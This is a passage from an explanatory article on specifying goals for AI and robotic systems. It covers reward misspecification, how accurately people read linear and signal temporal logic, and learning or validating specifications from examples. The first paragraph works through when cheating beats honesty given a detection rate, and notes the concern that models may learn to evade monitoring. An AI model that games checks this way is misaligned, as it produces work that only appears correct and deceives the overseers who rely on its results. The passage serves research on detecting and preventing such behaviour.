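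Suppose the model solves a task honestly 30% of the time and would pass 95% of the time by cheating. If detected cheating earns 0, honesty has the higher expected reward only when the developer detects more than 68% of cheating attempts. If detected cheating earns −1, that threshold falls to a third. Even then, any form of cheating that the detector misses still has a higher expected reward than honesty. METR has a related concern that future models might learn to evade monitoring instead of learning to behave well.

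A richer formalism doesn't help with a limit that nobody thought of. A constrained decision process could easily represent the force on the patient's arm as a cost with a maximum value, but someone must first realise that the robot might press too hard. Similarly, Knox and colleagues point out that a driving reward based on progress doesn't account for passengers' comfort unless the designer includes it. In the food and water task, the simplest format could already express the correct reward, so expressivity may not be the problem. Giving the experts more options would probably have created more opportunities for error.

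Vague words also make a task hard to specify. A designer can turn "always walk naturally" into the formula G natural, which makes "always" precise, but someone still has to decide which movements count as natural. In the study of rewards written by language models, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

### Do people read formal specifications correctly?

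The main argument for formal specifications is that they have one exact meaning, which a program can check. This helps only if the formula means what the designer thinks it means. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students who had taken lessons in linear temporal logic and researchers who had used it before.

| Task | Errors by students (2021) | Errors by researchers | Errors by students (2022) |
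|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The groups had 57, 29 and 11 people. Their most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the coffee task, this would change the formula for "never break anything" from G ¬broken to ¬broken, which requires only that nothing is broken at the start.

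Students also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "stay in the hall until the door opens" is false if the door never opens, even if the robot waits forever. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 missed this when translating formulas into English. Greenman and colleagues describe the formula G red U ¬red as impossible to satisfy, but under the usual definition it is true whenever the red light is off at the start, because an "until" formula is true if its second condition already holds.

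People find it even harder to predict what a specification allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include numbers and time limits. Participants judged whether every plan that met a specification would win a simple game of capture the flag, and they were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

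Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score better, but the correlation was only 0.28. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the specifications as English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. The researchers also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

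These results make ratings of readability weak evidence. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated how well specifications generated by a language model captured what each program was meant to do. They gave high ratings, but this doesn't show that they would notice a wrong specification.

### Learning a specification from examples

Alternatively, people can judge behaviour and a program can infer the specification. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does this for a version of LTL that describes finite trajectories. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each label eliminated half the remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough to choose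 among a million formulas, though real examples may eliminate fewer.

The results from Greenman and colleagues give some support to using examples. When they asked whether a given sequence satisfied a formula, about 11% of answers showed misconceptions, a lower error rate than in either translation task, although the different questions prevent a direct comparison. In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners who had the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the study also tested learning a reward directly from preferences. But a learned reward can be hard to inspect, and several rewards may fit the same preferences.

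Language models can also translate a request into a formula, but someone has to check the translation. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) generates specifications in two structurally different languages and tests whether they agree. Disagreement reveals a problem, but the two versions can agree because both contain the same misunderstanding. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies a related risk when a model sees both the requirement and a faulty program. If the model bases the specification on the program, a verifier may approve the faulty program.

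Examples can help here too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) studies whether language models can produce situations that a formal specification should accept or reject. For the rule "only students can be enrolled in courses", one test might include an enrolled student and another an enrolled teacher. A person can judge these cases without reading the specification, and a program can check whether the specification gives the same answers.

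Designers can sensibly use conversation and examples to find out what someone wants, and then use a formal specification to enforce whatever a program can detect. The result still depends on which events the specification includes. If it has no event for pressing too hard, every candidate formula treats a gentle scratch and a painful one alike. A user who accepts the gentle scratch and rejects the painful one therefore rules out every formula, which at least shows that the list of events is incomplete.
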